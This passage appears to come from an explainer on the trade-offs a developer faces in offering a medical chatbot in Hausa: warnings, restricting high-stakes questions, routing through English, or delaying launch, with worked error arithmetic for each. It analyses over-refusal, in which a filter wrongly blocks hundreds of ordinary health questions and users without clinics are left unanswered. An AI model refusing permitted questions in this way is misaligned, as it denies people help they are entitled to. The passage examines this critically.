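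**Answering with a warning** keeps the model available to everyone, but the warning helps only people who can act on it. Suppose 10,000 users each get one answer, 5% of the answers are dangerous, and a quarter of users check with a pharmacist who catches every mistake. Then 375 users would still follow dangerous advice, compared with 500 if nobody checked. People who live far from a pharmacy get the least protection, and cautious users may ignore good advice. Telling users in Hausa that no doctor has checked the model's medical answers in that language would be more useful than reminding them that AI makes mistakes.

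**Restricting high-stakes use** means that the model declines certain questions, for example about doses, and sends people to a clinic. This prevents some of the worst errors, but it leaves people who have no clinic to go to without an answer. It is also unequal, because an English speaker in the same town would still get an answer.

The restriction also depends on software that can recognise a high-stakes question in Hausa. Suppose 500 of 10,000 health questions are high-stakes, and the software blocks 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would block 400 high-stakes questions and 475 ordinary ones, and let the other 100 high-stakes questions through. A question about the rat poison *shinkafar bera* could easily be among those 100. Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both wrongful refusals and harmful answers in every language.

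A developer can reduce these drawbacks by having the model withhold less. When asked about a child's fever, the model could leave out the dose but still list the signs that the child needs immediate care, rather than refusing to discuss the fever at all.

**Routing through English** means translating a Hausa question into English, the language in which the model has been tested most, and translating the model's answer back into Hausa. Each translation can introduce a mistake. If 2% of the English answers are dangerous and each translation adds a dangerous error 5% of the time, the chance that at least one step goes wrong is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 11.6%. Routing would be safer only if more than 11.6% of the model's direct Hausa answers were dangerous. English also isn't always the safest language, as the results for Grok showed, and a good English answer may be based on American drugs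 or law.

The developer could skip the second translation and reply in English. This removes one source of error, but it shuts out people who can't read English, who often have the fewest other sources of advice. Showing both versions would let bilingual users compare them.

Waiting for reviewers before launch avoids harm from the model but leaves people with whatever advice they have now. It makes most sense for a product built for a particular purpose, such as a tool for Nigerian clinics. A general chatbot will answer in Hausa whether or not its developer planned for it, so waiting would mean blocking health questions in Hausa. Some users would then turn to a freely downloadable model with weaker safeguards.

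Waiting is also reasonable only if review is likely to happen. The earlier argument for a two-week review at Penda doesn't apply to an open-ended delay, especially if the developer isn't recruiting reviewers.

A developer can combine these choices. In Hausa, for example, it could answer general health questions with a specific warning, withhold doses but still list danger signs, and offer an English version to users who want one. It could also hold back a tool for clinics until local doctors have reviewed it, and publish the date by which it expects them to finish.
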